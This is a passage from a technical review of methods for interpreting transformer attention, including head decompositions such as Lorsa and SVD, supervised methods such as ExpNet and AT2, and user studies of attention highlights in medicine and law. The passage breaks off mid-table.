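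Position also complicates the breakdown, because many current models use rotary position embeddings, which make a head's response to two features depend on the distance between the tokens. The breakdown can include this effect, but Kamath and colleagues left position out of their examples.

Even a correct breakdown of one head may explain little of the model's output. Given a prompt that mentioned "Aunt Sally" and ended with another "Aunt", the model predicted "Sally". To prevent this, Kamath and colleagues had to remove a feature from the keys of roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, later heads compensate. When they kept the other heads' attention fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads.

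### Why a single head may be the wrong unit

There is good evidence from real models that one head can do several unrelated jobs. Luger and colleagues found this with the head that handles line widths, years and split words. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar finding about "successor heads", which help a model continue from "Monday" to "Tuesday" but also help with acronyms and copying.

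One job can also be spread over several heads. Under the "attention superposition" hypothesis, a layer fits in more jobs than it has heads by spreading jobs over shared heads. In a constructed example that He and colleagues cite, two heads do five jobs.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for signs of superposition in an 18-layer language model. They trained 100,000 features to reproduce the effect of a layer, and let each feature combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. They described this as moderate evidence for superposition. Other features seemed to span layers, since one set trained on two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate sets.

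In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence for spreading. They removed one component of a layer's query weights in a small four-layer language model, and attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. They point out that this isn't necessarily superposition, which requires more jobs than heads to share them. The evidence for superposition in real models is still indirect.

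Putelli and colleagues found a head that usually links "lesions" to "non" in Italian radiology reports. If other heads also link these words, switching this one off as a test might change few labels even if the classifier relies on negation.

### Sparse autoencoders and Low-Rank Sparse Attention

An early response, in 2024, was to train sparse autoencoders on the combined output of an attention layer, so that features didn't have to match individual heads. He et al. cite two studies in which several heads contributed to the same feature. Jermyn et al. also found such features broadly interpretable, but note that these features don't help explain why a head attended to a particular token.

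Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), developed by He and colleagues, replaces a layer's heads with thousands of smaller units. Groups of units share an attention pattern, but each unit can add to the model's vectors along only one direction, and only the most active units contribute at each token. Training adjusts the units until their total output matches the original layer's. For Pythia-160M, a small language model, the team replaced the 12 heads in each layer with about 6,000 units. These units share 96 sets of query and key weights, and 64 of them are active at a time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the team replaced the 32 heads in each layer with about 32,000 units.

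Some of the units have very specific roles. Given "36+62=", three units in Llama respond to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

The team also asked GPT-4o to describe units and then predict their behaviour from the descriptions. Lorsa did better than sparse autoencoders in 6 of 24 comparisons and worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. So Lorsa's units are about as easy to describe as those of sparse autoencoders, and Lorsa's also come with attention patterns.

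In Pythia, about half the units came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. These figures are from the paper's appendix, but its main text puts the share spread over several heads at about 25%. Either figure depends on Lorsa having found the right units, which is uncertain. In one test, the units left about 11% of the variation in the layer's output unexplained. The team had hoped to give each unit its own small queries and keys, but shrinking them made the results much worse, so units share them. Lorsa therefore simplifies what a head writes more than it simplifies the computation that determines where the head attends.

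Researchers can now combine Lorsa with similar replacements for the feed-forward steps. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers this for Qwen3-1.7B.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Bushnaq and colleagues split the model's own weight matrices into simple components instead of training a replacement layer. The components add up to the original matrices, apart from a small leftover. Training favours splits in which each input needs few components and the rest can be removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. In their 67-million-parameter model, about 10,000 components remained in use, and an average token needed 205 of them.

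An attention score is again a sum over pairs, this time of query and key components. The second layer had only 15 active query components and 48 active key components, so there were at most 720 pairs to examine. One query component responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and one key component responds to "it". Together they make two heads attend from the verb back to "it", sometimes to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

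The split isn't fully faithful to the model. Keeping only the components with any estimated importance left a model that predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. It held up fairly well against a short search for damaging combinations of removals, but a longer search made its predictions very different from the original's.

One of their examples shows that short explanations can mislead. For "The princess lost", the original model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. With only six components active, the probability rose to 0.895, so these six might look like the whole explanation. But when the team kept the six and partly restored the others in the most damaging way, the probability fell below 0.0005. The other components clearly matter, even though the model can make this prediction without them. Pawar and colleagues' test, which used a few sentences from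 a legal case without the rest of the text, has a similar weakness.

A different approach is to retrain the model so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) illustrates this with a four-layer model that adds two-digit numbers. The ordinary and sparse versions both add correctly, but the sparse one has a much more readable attention pattern. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists the need for further training as the drawback. The resulting explanation would also describe the retrained classifier rather than the one already in use.

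### Reading features from a head's weights

Franco and colleagues study a method that needs no training. A singular value decomposition rewrites the head's matrix W as a sum of simple parts, so the attention score becomes

$$s = \sum_{k} (x^{T} u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^{T} y).$$

Each part compares one query direction, $u_k$, with one key direction, $v_k$, and $\sigma_k$ sets its size. If these directions match features, each part corresponds to one pair of features, so there is no need to check every possible pair.

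There is no obvious reason why a head's directions should match the model's features, so Franco and colleagues first built a small model in which they could see the features. They trained a head to attend when one feature appeared in the query token and another in the key token. After training, the head's leading pair of directions lined up with those two features, and the same happened with 20 pairs of features at once. They also proved that a single pair lines up exactly if the features are spread evenly in all directions. When the features were about as uneven as those in GPT-2, the match was looser, but the average cosine similarity was still above 0.75.

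Nobody knows the true features in real models, so the team tested whether a few parts account for most of the attention to a token, as they should if directions match features. In Pythia-160M, they looked at heads already known to help work out which person a sentence refers to. Typically, one to four of a head's 64 parts were enough to account for most of the attention. Rotating the directions at random removed this effect, so it wasn't just a result of a few large values of σ.

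The important parts were often among those with the smallest σ, so keeping only the largest parts, as people often do with PCA, would have discarded them.

This is good evidence that the directions are meaningful, but it doesn't show that each one is a feature. Some heads needed more parts, and the team chose heads with a known role in the task. The method also treats each head separately, so it doesn't solve the problem of jobs spread over several heads.

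*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) starts from a property that the researcher chooses. It compares how queries and keys vary together when the property matches and when it doesn't, and uses the difference to find the relevant directions. This method could suit a domain classifier whose developers already suspect that a specific property, such as negation, matters.

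### Medical coding and the cost for other classifiers

The applications closest to domain text come from medical coding, which assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to clinical notes. *Beyond Label Attention* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024) studied a 110-million-parameter medical encoder with a separate set of attention weights for each code. For the code "postoperative wound infection", these weights highlighted the seemingly irrelevant word "and". The encoder had already mixed information from other words into the vector at "and". Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found a feature for failed wound healing in that vector.

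They then checked other stop words with high weights for a code. In 91% of cases, the code was among the ten most closely linked to one of the word's strongest features. They established the links by removing features and measuring the change in each code's probability, so the links reflect the features' effect on predictions rather than just a match between words. The test is still fairly easy to pass, because a word can have several strong features, and ten codes count as a match for each.

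*DILA* (2024), by the same researchers, builds features into the classifier itself. It computes a token's attention score for a code by multiplying each of the token's features by a learned number that links the feature to the code, then adding the results. Two medical experts tried to pick the odd one out of five text snippets, four of which activated the same feature. They were right 67% and 69% of the time, compared with 43% and 42% for the ordinary model's internal units and 20% by chance.

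Both studies explain the final attention layer that assigns codes, but not the encoder heads below it, which had moved the information about the wound to the token "and". The main demonstrations of feature pairs, Lorsa, parameter decomposition and singular vectors use general language models.

Applying the singular-vector method to a BERT-base classifier would require little computation, since decomposing the matrices of its 144 heads should take seconds or minutes. BERT adds learned constants to its queries and keys, so the formula would need a few more terms. Most of the effort would go into finding out what each direction means.

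Lorsa would take more compute, but probably not a prohibitive amount. Pythia-160M has attention layers of the same size as BERT-base's, and Lorsa used 18 million parameters for each. Twelve layers would need 216 million, about twice as many as BERT-base has. He et al. trained on 800 million tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training all twelve layers on that many tokens would take about 10^18 operations, or a few hours on one modern data-centre GPU if no runs have to be repeated.

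Finding enough text may be harder. *Beyond Label Attention* used 38,427 clinical notes for training. At about 1,900 tokens each, that is about 73 million tokens, less than a tenth of what Lorsa used. Courtman and colleagues' 2,038 radiology reports would contain far fewer. Developers would probably have to add unlabelled reports from the same field.

Parameter decomposition would probably take the most compute, because its training repeatedly searches for components whose removal damages the model's output. BERT-base also has about three times as many parameters outside its vocabulary table as the model Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

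Someone then has to interpret the results. In *DILA*, a medical language model passed the odd-one-out test on only 3,524 of 6,088 active features, so experts would still need to check many labels. Developers could save time by starting with the last layer, where they would have to explain only the [CLS] query in each head.

They could also remove the negation feature from the vector at "no" and see whether the predicted label changes. Unlike deleting the word, this leaves the report's text intact, but it can still produce a vector that differs from any in training.

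## Learning from labels which attention weights matter

Unlike PCA and clustering, supervised decomposition uses labels to find the attention weights that matter. In the invented PCA example where only the second component separated the classes, supervised decomposition would have found the "no" column immediately.

The labels determine what the result means. Training on document classes tests whether attention contains information about the class. Training on words that people marked as reasons produces displays that people are likely to find convincing. Learning what the model itself relied on requires labels that record how removing words changes its output.

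### Identifying books from attention alone

An informal experiment with GPT-2 small, an older language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, tested how much can be learned about a text from its attention matrices. A hobbyist ran 32-token snippets through the model and stacked the 144 matrices from each snippet like the colour channels of a photograph. An image classifier then predicted each snippet's source from the matrices alone. It distinguished snippets of *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* from strings of random words more than 99% of the time. When the possible sources were seven works, including *Dracula*, Plato's *Republic* and Shakespeare's sonnets, plus the random strings, its accuracy was still well over 90%.

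The experimenter had expected this harder test to fail, because the matrices contain no telltale words such as "Watson". But GPT-2 computes every weight from the tokens' vectors, so the weights still carry information about the words. Some heads attend to earlier copies of a word, which shows where a snippet repeats itself. Others link the pieces of a split word, which shows where the rare names are. Attention to punctuation and line breaks could reveal sentence length, and the sonnets, with their regular line breaks, were among the easiest texts to recognise. Some of this information may come from how each file was formatted rather than from the author's style. The classifier also had many inputs, since 144 matrices of this size contain about 76,000 nonzero weights.

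None of this explains a decision by GPT-2, which was only predicting the next token and never had to identify the book. Similarly, if an image classifier could sort radiology reports into normal and abnormal from a radiology classifier's attention matrices, the matrices would contain information about the label, but the radiology classifier might still reach its label in another way. Comparing the image classifier with a simple one that uses only word lengths and punctuation would show how much of the result depends on attention.

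### Why 144 head statistics can fit any labels

An image classifier is itself hard to interpret, so a linear model is a more natural choice for an explanation. It could describe each report by one number per head, such as the weight that [CLS] puts on [SEP], and learn a coefficient for each:

$$\text{score} = b + \sum_{h=1}^{144} w_h x_h$$

A positive score means "abnormal", and large coefficients seem to identify the heads that matter. With few reports, however, they identify almost nothing.

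Suppose there are 100 reports, and the score must be exactly 1 for every abnormal report and −1 for every normal one. That gives 100 equations with 145 unknowns (144 coefficients and b). If the reports are in general position, meaning roughly that no exact linear relationship connects their numbers, the equations have a solution for any set of labels, so even labels chosen by coin toss could be fitted with 100% accuracy on these reports. Similarly, in two dimensions, a straight line can separate three points that aren't on one line, however they are labeled.

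The solution isn't unique either, because there are 45 independent ways to change the coefficients without changing any of the 100 scores. Which heads look important therefore depends partly on the fitting software. Adding reports helps only gradually, and even with 290 reports, half of all possible labellings can still be separated perfectly.

Testing on new reports reveals this kind of fit, because a model trained on coin-toss labels will get about half of them right. But analysts often try several layers, statistics and settings and keep whichever does best on the test reports, which inflates the measured accuracy. A good control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including those choices, many times. If accuracy is 75% with the real labels and averages 68% with shuffled ones, most of the gain over chance comes from picking the best of many options.

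Shuffling won't rule out a real difference in attention that has nothing to do with the classifier's decision. Abnormal reports may be longer, for example, and in a longer report each word gets less attention on average. Many heads would then predict the label even if the classifier ignored them. A model trained only on report length would reveal this problem. Anyone who wants to explain the classifier should train on the labels it predicted, including its mistakes, instead of the correct ones.

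### Attention probes

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, uses document labels to train new attention weights instead of selecting among the model's own. Its attention probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal vectors. Ordinary probes need one vector per text, so they average all the tokens' vectors or use only the last. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token:

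$$a_t^{(h)} = \mathrm{softmax}_t\big(q_h \cdot x_t + p_h t\big), \qquad \text{output} = \sum_h \sum_t a_t^{(h)}\, V_h x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the model's vector at token t, $q_h$ is a learned query, $p_h$ is a learned preference for early or late tokens, and $V_h$ turns vectors into class scores. Each head produces one weight per token, so there is no matrix to condense.

The group tested probes on three layers each of Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. On datasets that included news topics and banking questions, probes with eight heads mostly beat averaging, while probes with one head gave mixed results. On a second collection, one head was enough to beat averaging, but eight heads were not clearly better than using the last token. This is odd because an attention probe with an extreme preference for late tokens is a last-token probe. The probe's design therefore can't be what limited its performance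 here, and the cause is probably how it was trained.

Extra heads generally improved accuracy but also spread the attention more evenly, which makes the weights harder to read. On a collection of short biographies, a single-head probe attended to gender-related words. The collection records both gender and profession, so this would be worrying in a probe for profession but expected in a probe for gender.

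These weights enter directly into the probe's decision, as they did in the recurrent classifiers that Jain and Wallace studied. But they explain the probe, and Gemma may use the same vectors differently. The vectors also already mix information from several words.

### ExpNet and the words people mark

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) uses human rationales as labels to train a small network, ExpNet, without changing BERT. ExpNet reads BERT's attention weights and predicts whether a person would mark each token as a reason for the text's classification.

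For each token, ExpNet takes 24 numbers from BERT's last layer. Twelve are the weights that [CLS] puts on the token, one per head, and the other twelve are the weights that the token puts on [CLS]. A hidden layer of 16 units combines them, and the network outputs a probability. The network has 417 parameters. ExpNet marks every token that scores above 0.5, or the highest-scoring token if none does.

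The tests covered sentiment in film reviews (SST-2), grammatical errors (CoLA) and offensive posts (HateXplain), with a separately fine-tuned BERT for each task. Each time, ExpNet was trained on two tasks and tested on the third. Only HateXplain came with human marks for training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the training texts for the other two, so the HateXplain test used a network that had learned entirely from a language model's marks. People marked the test texts, although according to an appendix they verified some of Claude's marks there, which could have biased their judgements towards Claude's.

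The F1 scores here compare the words that each method marked with the words that people marked:

| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random marking | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Average last-layer attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Attention rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| SHAP | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.276 |
| Best established method | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
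| ExpNet, weights from [CLS] only | 0.397 | 0.391 | 0.484 |
| ExpNet, weights to [CLS] only | 0.269 | 0.384 | 0.503 |

ExpNet had the highest F1 on every task, which is impressive for a small network that hadn't been trained on the task. Attention also transferred better than BERT's hidden states. A network that used the hidden states instead scored only 0.198 on CoLA and 0.334 on HateXplain.

But some of the comparisons are weak. One of the paper's thirteen baselines is random marking, and on CoLA it beat the other twelve, which are all established methods. Those twelve did badly because each had to mark 15 tokens per sentence, and most CoLA sentences are shorter than that. Several therefore found every word that people had marked, but only about 22% of the words they marked were right. Marking every word gives an F1 of about 0.355, and nearly all twelve scored close to that.

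The random score of 0.387 is suspicious. If people marked only 22% of the words, random marking shouldn't score above 0.355 on average either, however many words it marks. The 0.387 probably comes from different data or a different way of counting. In any case, the CoLA results are weak evidence of how ExpNet compares with other methods.

The number of marked words matters on SST-2 as well. Judging by precision and recall, ExpNet marked about 2.3 times as many words there as people did, while the best established methods marked fewer than people did. Mihaila also reports AUROC, which measures how well a method ranks the words and doesn't depend on how many it marks. ExpNet had the highest AUROC on SST-2, but some gradient methods did slightly better on CoLA and HateXplain. So ExpNet is competitive at ranking words, and part of its lead in F1 comes from how many words it marks. Even so, Rollout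 did very badly on SST-2, with about half the score of random marking.

### What ExpNet's score measures

ExpNet is trained on human marks and tested against them, so a high score means that its explanations are plausible. If a classifier recognised offensive posts by their punctuation, training would still reward ExpNet for marking the insults. Mihaila also removed all posts and sentences that BERT had classified wrongly from both training and testing. In these cases, the basis for BERT's classification is most likely to differ from a person's.

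On HateXplain, the version of ExpNet that used only the weights from tokens to [CLS] scored 0.503, better than the full network. But in BERT's last layer, only the weights from [CLS] to tokens can affect the label. ExpNet's best result on offensive posts therefore came entirely from weights that had no effect on BERT's decisions. These weights can still show which words are offensive, because the last layer computes them from vectors that contain this information.

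Mihaila argues that plausibility is the better standard for high-stakes uses, partly because deletion tests produce unnatural text. This is reasonable if the aim is to highlight passages for a human reader, which ExpNet does quickly, at about 14 texts per second compared with 0.12 for LIME. Someone checking whether a classifier has learned a bad shortcut needs a different method.

### Training attention to match human marks

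ExpNet leaves the classifier alone. Another approach adds human rationales to the classifier's own training, so that its attention moves towards the words people marked:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} + \lambda \cdot \text{distance}(\text{attention}, \text{rationale})$$

In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) used words marked by human annotators to train the attention weights of recurrent classifiers. Attention became more plausible, and the classifiers remained about as accurate as before on hate speech and restaurant reviews. They also replaced the human marks with a rule that favours nouns, verbs and adjectives that annotators often mark. On restaurant reviews, this sometimes produced more plausible attention than the human marks did. The rule doesn't use any information from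 the classifier, so a heat map can become more convincing without showing anything new about how the classifier works.

Nguyen and colleagues found that adding recurrent layers made attention less plausible whichever method they used, and they doubted that the approach would carry over to deep transformers. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) showed that it does, at least for plausibility, by training the [CLS] row of a single BERT attention head on HateXplain's rationales. The F1 score for how often the highlighted words overlapped well with the human marks rose from 0.019 to 0.537. The classifier's own F1 hardly changed, from 0.671 to 0.683.

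All twelve heads in the layer could learn the human rationales about equally well, and so could averages over the heads in five other layers. This suggests that the training makes whichever head it targets match the rationales, rather than finding a head that already selects the evidence.

The results are mixed, although Eilertsen and colleagues describe the new explanations as more faithful. When they removed the highlighted words, the predicted probability fell by 0.417, less than the 0.447 found in earlier work for an ordinary BERT's attention. When they kept only the highlighted words, their classifier did slightly better than that BERT. In one post that used a reclaimed slur in a friendly way, the trained head put over 99% of its weight on the slur, which would lead a reader of the heat map to expect an offensive label, but the classifier correctly labelled the post as inoffensive.

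Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested directly whether such training changes what a classifier relies on. They trained a transformer on film-review sentences and guided its last-layer attention towards human rationales. Then they measured plausibility with several other methods that the training had not targeted. These included rollout, gradients multiplied by the input, and ALTI and DecompX, which follow contributions through all the layers. If the classifier really relied more on the marked words, the other methods should have agreed more with people too. A score of 100 means that a method ranks every marked word above every unmarked one:

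| Training | Last-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient × input | ALTI | DecompX | Classifier F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 93.0 |
| Attention guided | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 93.6 |
| Rollout guided, strict | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 90.8 |

Guided attention more than doubled the targeted score but barely changed the others, apart from a small rise in ALTI. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the classifier can satisfy the extra loss in its last layer and still use other words in the layers below. A transformer can do this easily because, by the last layer, the vector at a marked word can contain information from anywhere in the text.

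The strict version in the last row forced rollout, which covers all the layers, to match the rationales closely. This time the results of every method moved closer to the words people had marked, so the classifier probably did rely more on those words. But it became less accurate, both on these sentences and on reviews from other sources. A good classifier apparently needs more than the words that people mark. A developer can make attention look human without losing accuracy, but making the classifier depend more on human reasons lowers its accuracy somewhat.

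Some researchers use rationales mainly to improve accuracy. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) used them to guide last-layer attention in four models of about 110 to 160 million parameters, on 14 versions of six tasks. Averaged over three runs, the guidance helped in 27 of the 56 combinations, about what one would expect if it had no effect. In the best case, it raised BERT's F1 by 14% at recognising arguments on topics it hadn't trained on, compared with 1% on familiar topics. Guidance may help when the training texts contain topic words that don't carry over to new topics, but Kamp and colleagues found no consistent pattern across models.

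### Rationales in medical coding

Rationales have their clearest practical use in medical coding, where a person checking a code needs to find the passage that supports it. *MDACE* (2023) compares ordinary attention with attention trained on evidence that people marked in clinical records. The trained version's highlights are easier to use. For atrial fibrillation, ordinary attention picked out only "atrial", while the trained version picked out the full name. For congestive heart failure, ordinary attention picked out "congestive" and the trained version picked out the whole phrase.

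For acute kidney failure, ordinary attention selected "renal" and "creatinine", a substance doctors measure to assess kidney function. The trained version selected "acute renal failure", as the annotator had, and a separate "renal failure", but not "creatinine". A coder would prefer the trained version's list, but a developer might have learned more from the ordinary one, because it suggests that the original model had connected the lab value with the diagnosis.

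*The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) finds that supervised training produces more exact matches with the marked evidence and fewer empty or wrong highlights. An unsupervised method, which penalises the model for being too sensitive to small changes in its input, did about as well overall, but it still used marked evidence to set the score a word needs to be highlighted. The paper therefore recommends paying for annotation when exact matches matter and says it may be unnecessary otherwise.

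### Learning from the effect of deletions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues replaced human labels with measurements of the model. Their method, AT2, gives each attention head a coefficient and scores a token by adding up its weighted attention:

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_i^{(\ell,h)}$$

Here $a_i^{(\ell,h)}$ is the attention that the generated text pays to token i in head h of layer ℓ, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is that head's coefficient. If all the coefficients are equal, this is ordinary averaged attention.

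For example, suppose one head gives the words in "no nodules seen" weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Averaging the two heads ranks "seen" first, at 0.50, with "no" at 0.35. If the first head's weights predict the effect of deleting a word much better, AT2 might learn a coefficient of 2 for the first head and 0.1 for the second. Then "no" scores 1.21 and "seen" only 0.48.

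To learn the coefficients, the team took 2,000 texts and made 32 copies of each, deleting each token with a probability of one half. For each copy, they recorded how likely the model was to produce its original response. They then trained the coefficients so that the total score of the remaining tokens correlated as closely as possible with those measurements. This took about 64,000 runs of the model, but it only has to be done once, because scoring a new text needs no deletions.

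Overfitting is unlikely here, unlike with 100 reports and 144 statistics. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so there are about 62 measurements for each coefficient, although measurements from the same text aren't independent. Coefficients that the team learned from a general collection of instructions also worked nearly as well on new tasks.

The team tested AT2 on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, which answered questions about documents or summarised them, and on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning first. They removed the five highest-scoring tokens or sentences and measured how much less likely the response became. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. AT2 consistently beat both averaged attention and gradients. It did about as well as a method that makes at least 32 new deletions for every text, and took less than half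 as long as running the model once. Averaged attention did particularly badly on Phi-3.5-mini, so that model's weights did contain useful information that was lost in averaging.

This is the best evidence in this group that attention weights can support a faithful explanation, because the labels come from the model's behaviour and the test uses new texts. It has the usual limits of deletion tests, since a text with half its tokens missing is unlike anything the model normally reads. AT2 also adds up separate effects, so it can't represent two words that matter only together, such as "no" and "nodules". A model choosing between two likely words may attend to evidence for both, but AT2 has to explain only the one it produced. When a classifier finds two labels likely, some of the highlighted words could support the one it didn't choose.

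The coefficients are less informative than the scores. In Phi-3.5-mini the largest were mostly in the middle layers, but in the other two models they were scattered throughout the layers. A large coefficient means that a head's attention predicts the effect of deleting the tokens it attends to, not that switching off the head would change the response. A head that matters a great deal could also get a small coefficient. If the head collects information about a wound infection from the position of "and", as in the medical coding example, deleting "and" may barely change the response, in which case AT2 will learn a small coefficient for it.

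Cohen-Wang and colleagues worked with models that generate text, but their method should be easy to adapt to a BERT classifier. It would need 144 coefficients for the [CLS] rows, and the measurements would be changes in the predicted label's score. Making 32 deletions for each of Courtman and colleagues' 2,038 radiology reports would take about 65,000 runs, which a modern GPU could finish in minutes. The method would save less computation than it does with a large model, because deleting each word of a 500-word report in turn takes only 500 runs of BERT. Those runs also measure the effect of deleting each word directly instead of predicting it from attention.

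## Tests of attention displays with readers and domain experts

An attention display is useful only if its readers understand it and work better because of it. Researchers have tested these displays with doctors, legal editors, law students and office workers. Readers sometimes found the highlighted words sensible or worked faster with them, but none of these experiments showed that the displays help experts catch more of a text classifier's mistakes.

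### Five medical experts and 1,000 articles

In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), Carvallo, Parra and colleagues asked five medical experts from different specialties to sort research articles by study design, such as systematic review or randomised trial. Each expert labelled 200 articles on Epistemonikos, a platform for evidence-based medicine. The transformer XLNet suggested a label and gave its probability. XLNet had an average F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for BERT.

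The team averaged the last layer's attention over its heads to get one score per word. The experts saw abstracts as plain text or with higher scores shown by a darker background, darker text, or a longer bar under the word. After each article, they rated how much the highlights and the probability had helped, from 1 to 5.

The experts didn't find the highlights very helpful. For systematic reviews, their ratings averaged 2.58 for background colour and 1.75 for bars. For randomised trials, they averaged 2.34 for darker text and 1.62 for bars. Ratings for the model's probability averaged above 4 for every type of article. In a second phase, the experts could choose a display or turn the highlights off, but the paper doesn't report what they chose, so the evidence that they preferred colour and darker text to bars comes from the ratings.

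In a workload questionnaire, background colour had the lowest average score for mental demand, at 37 compared with 46 for plain text. Plain text had the lowest score for frustration, and the experts thought they performed best with it. These differences could easily be due to chance, because only five people took part and their scores varied widely.

Carvallo and colleagues don't report whether the highlights made the experts more accurate, and their design could hardly have detected an improvement. At 97% accuracy, the model would make only about 30 mistakes in 1,000 articles, or seven or eight for each of the four conditions. The low ratings apply to just one way of condensing attention weights, and another might help more.

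### Why the preferred display may be the wrong one

Carvallo and colleagues found the low ratings for bars surprising, because people usually judge lengths more accurately than shades. An earlier experiment with lay readers suggests that bars do have an advantage. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 people 150 sentences each, with the words shaded at random. People rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been "to the model". Only the shade should have mattered, but word length, sentence length and several other factors also affected the ratings.

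Short words tended to get lower ratings, which is a problem in a radiology report where the important word is "no". Bar charts removed the effect of word length. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, found that the shading of neighbouring words also affects how readers judge a word, so a reader may judge "no" differently when "nodules" beside it is dark. Medical experts may make these mistakes less often than lay readers, but their preference for colour doesn't show that they read it correctly.

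### One physician and 100 medical codes

In an older test, a physician judged passages that attention had selected. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a convolutional classifier called CAML to label hospital discharge summaries with diagnosis and procedure codes from a set of almost 9,000 (*Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, 2018). CAML computes separate attention weights for each code.

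For 100 predicted codes, the physician saw snippets that four methods had picked from the patient's notes, without knowing which method had picked which. Each snippet consisted of the method's top four words and up to five words on either side. The physician selected those that adequately explained the code, and could mark some as highly informative:

| How the snippet was chosen | Informative | Highly informative |
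|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

The second method looks for words in the notes that resemble the code's official description, without using a classifier. The physician still found its snippets about as informative as CAML's. Mullenbach and colleagues note that the method had an unfair advantage, because they left out cases in which no words matched, about 12% of the test set. Even so, the result shows that a physician can find a snippet informative when it contains no information about how a classifier chose the code.

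A snippet can also be faithful without being plausible. For systolic heart failure, attention highlighted a passage about a leaking heart valve, which the physician didn't select. CAML may have relied on that passage, but the physician's ratings can't show whether it did because they measure only plausibility.

### Highlights for legal work

In *Cognitive Assistance for Administrative Adjudication* (2017), Branting, Yeh and colleagues proposed using attention to help officials decide routine cases. They trained hierarchical attention networks on veterans' appeals and disputes over internet domain names. In one appeal, a single sentence received 74% of the attention. The sentence was legally important because it turned a moot issue into one the board could grant. They predicted that highlighting such text would make decisions faster and more accurate.

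*Scalable and explainable legal prediction* (Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of attention highlights with 61 people. The network could predict decisions, but the highlights "did not demonstrably improve human decision speed or accuracy". An experiment of this size could miss a small benefit. Still, *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction* (Branting, 2020) describes the approach as ineffective for decision support. It recommends models that first identify legally relevant facts, such as whether a domain name contains someone's entire trademark, and then predict the outcome from them.

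In *Towards Explainable AI*, Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021) had two experienced legal editors at Thomson Reuters check and correct machine-written summaries of the allegations in court cases. The editors took a median of 83 seconds per case with attention highlights on the source text, compared with 148 seconds without highlights. Highlights based on matching phrases between the summary and the source saved almost no time.

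This was a small pilot, with 22 cases per condition, and the times also varied for reasons other than the highlights. In a second round with new cases, one editor took a median of 72 seconds with no highlights. But it makes sense that highlights would help more here than in classification, because an editor checking a sentence in a summary has to find the passage it came from, and a highlight can point to it. Someone deciding a whole case may have to weigh many passages, including ones the model ignored.

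The editors also trusted the summaries more with attention highlights, though not always for good reasons. One said the many shades of blue suggested that the system had looked at the whole case, which "even if it got it wrong made me trust it more". But the team had attention weights only for the first 4,800 tokens and set the rest to zero. An editor also felt confident that a case involved no injuries because the highlights didn't show any, which is risky because a model can miss an injury and leave the passage pale.

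*Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of the same kind of highlights with 206 law students. All the students read three legal complaints with machine-written summaries and answered questions, but only some saw highlights. The highlights had no detectable effect on how students divided their time between parts of a document. In one document, students with highlights moved through the text at a somewhat steadier pace. The analysis covered reading behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the highlights improved the students' answers.

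### CLS-A and the missing plain-text condition

Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol*, measured both speed and accuracy, though on film texts instead of specialised ones. Their word score, CLS-A, is the last layer's [CLS] row averaged over the heads, here from DistilBERT. Employees of a data science consulting firm each sorted 100 texts into two classes. For each text, the program shaded the words according to CLS-A, LIME, SHAP or random numbers:

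| Task | Measure | CLS-A | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
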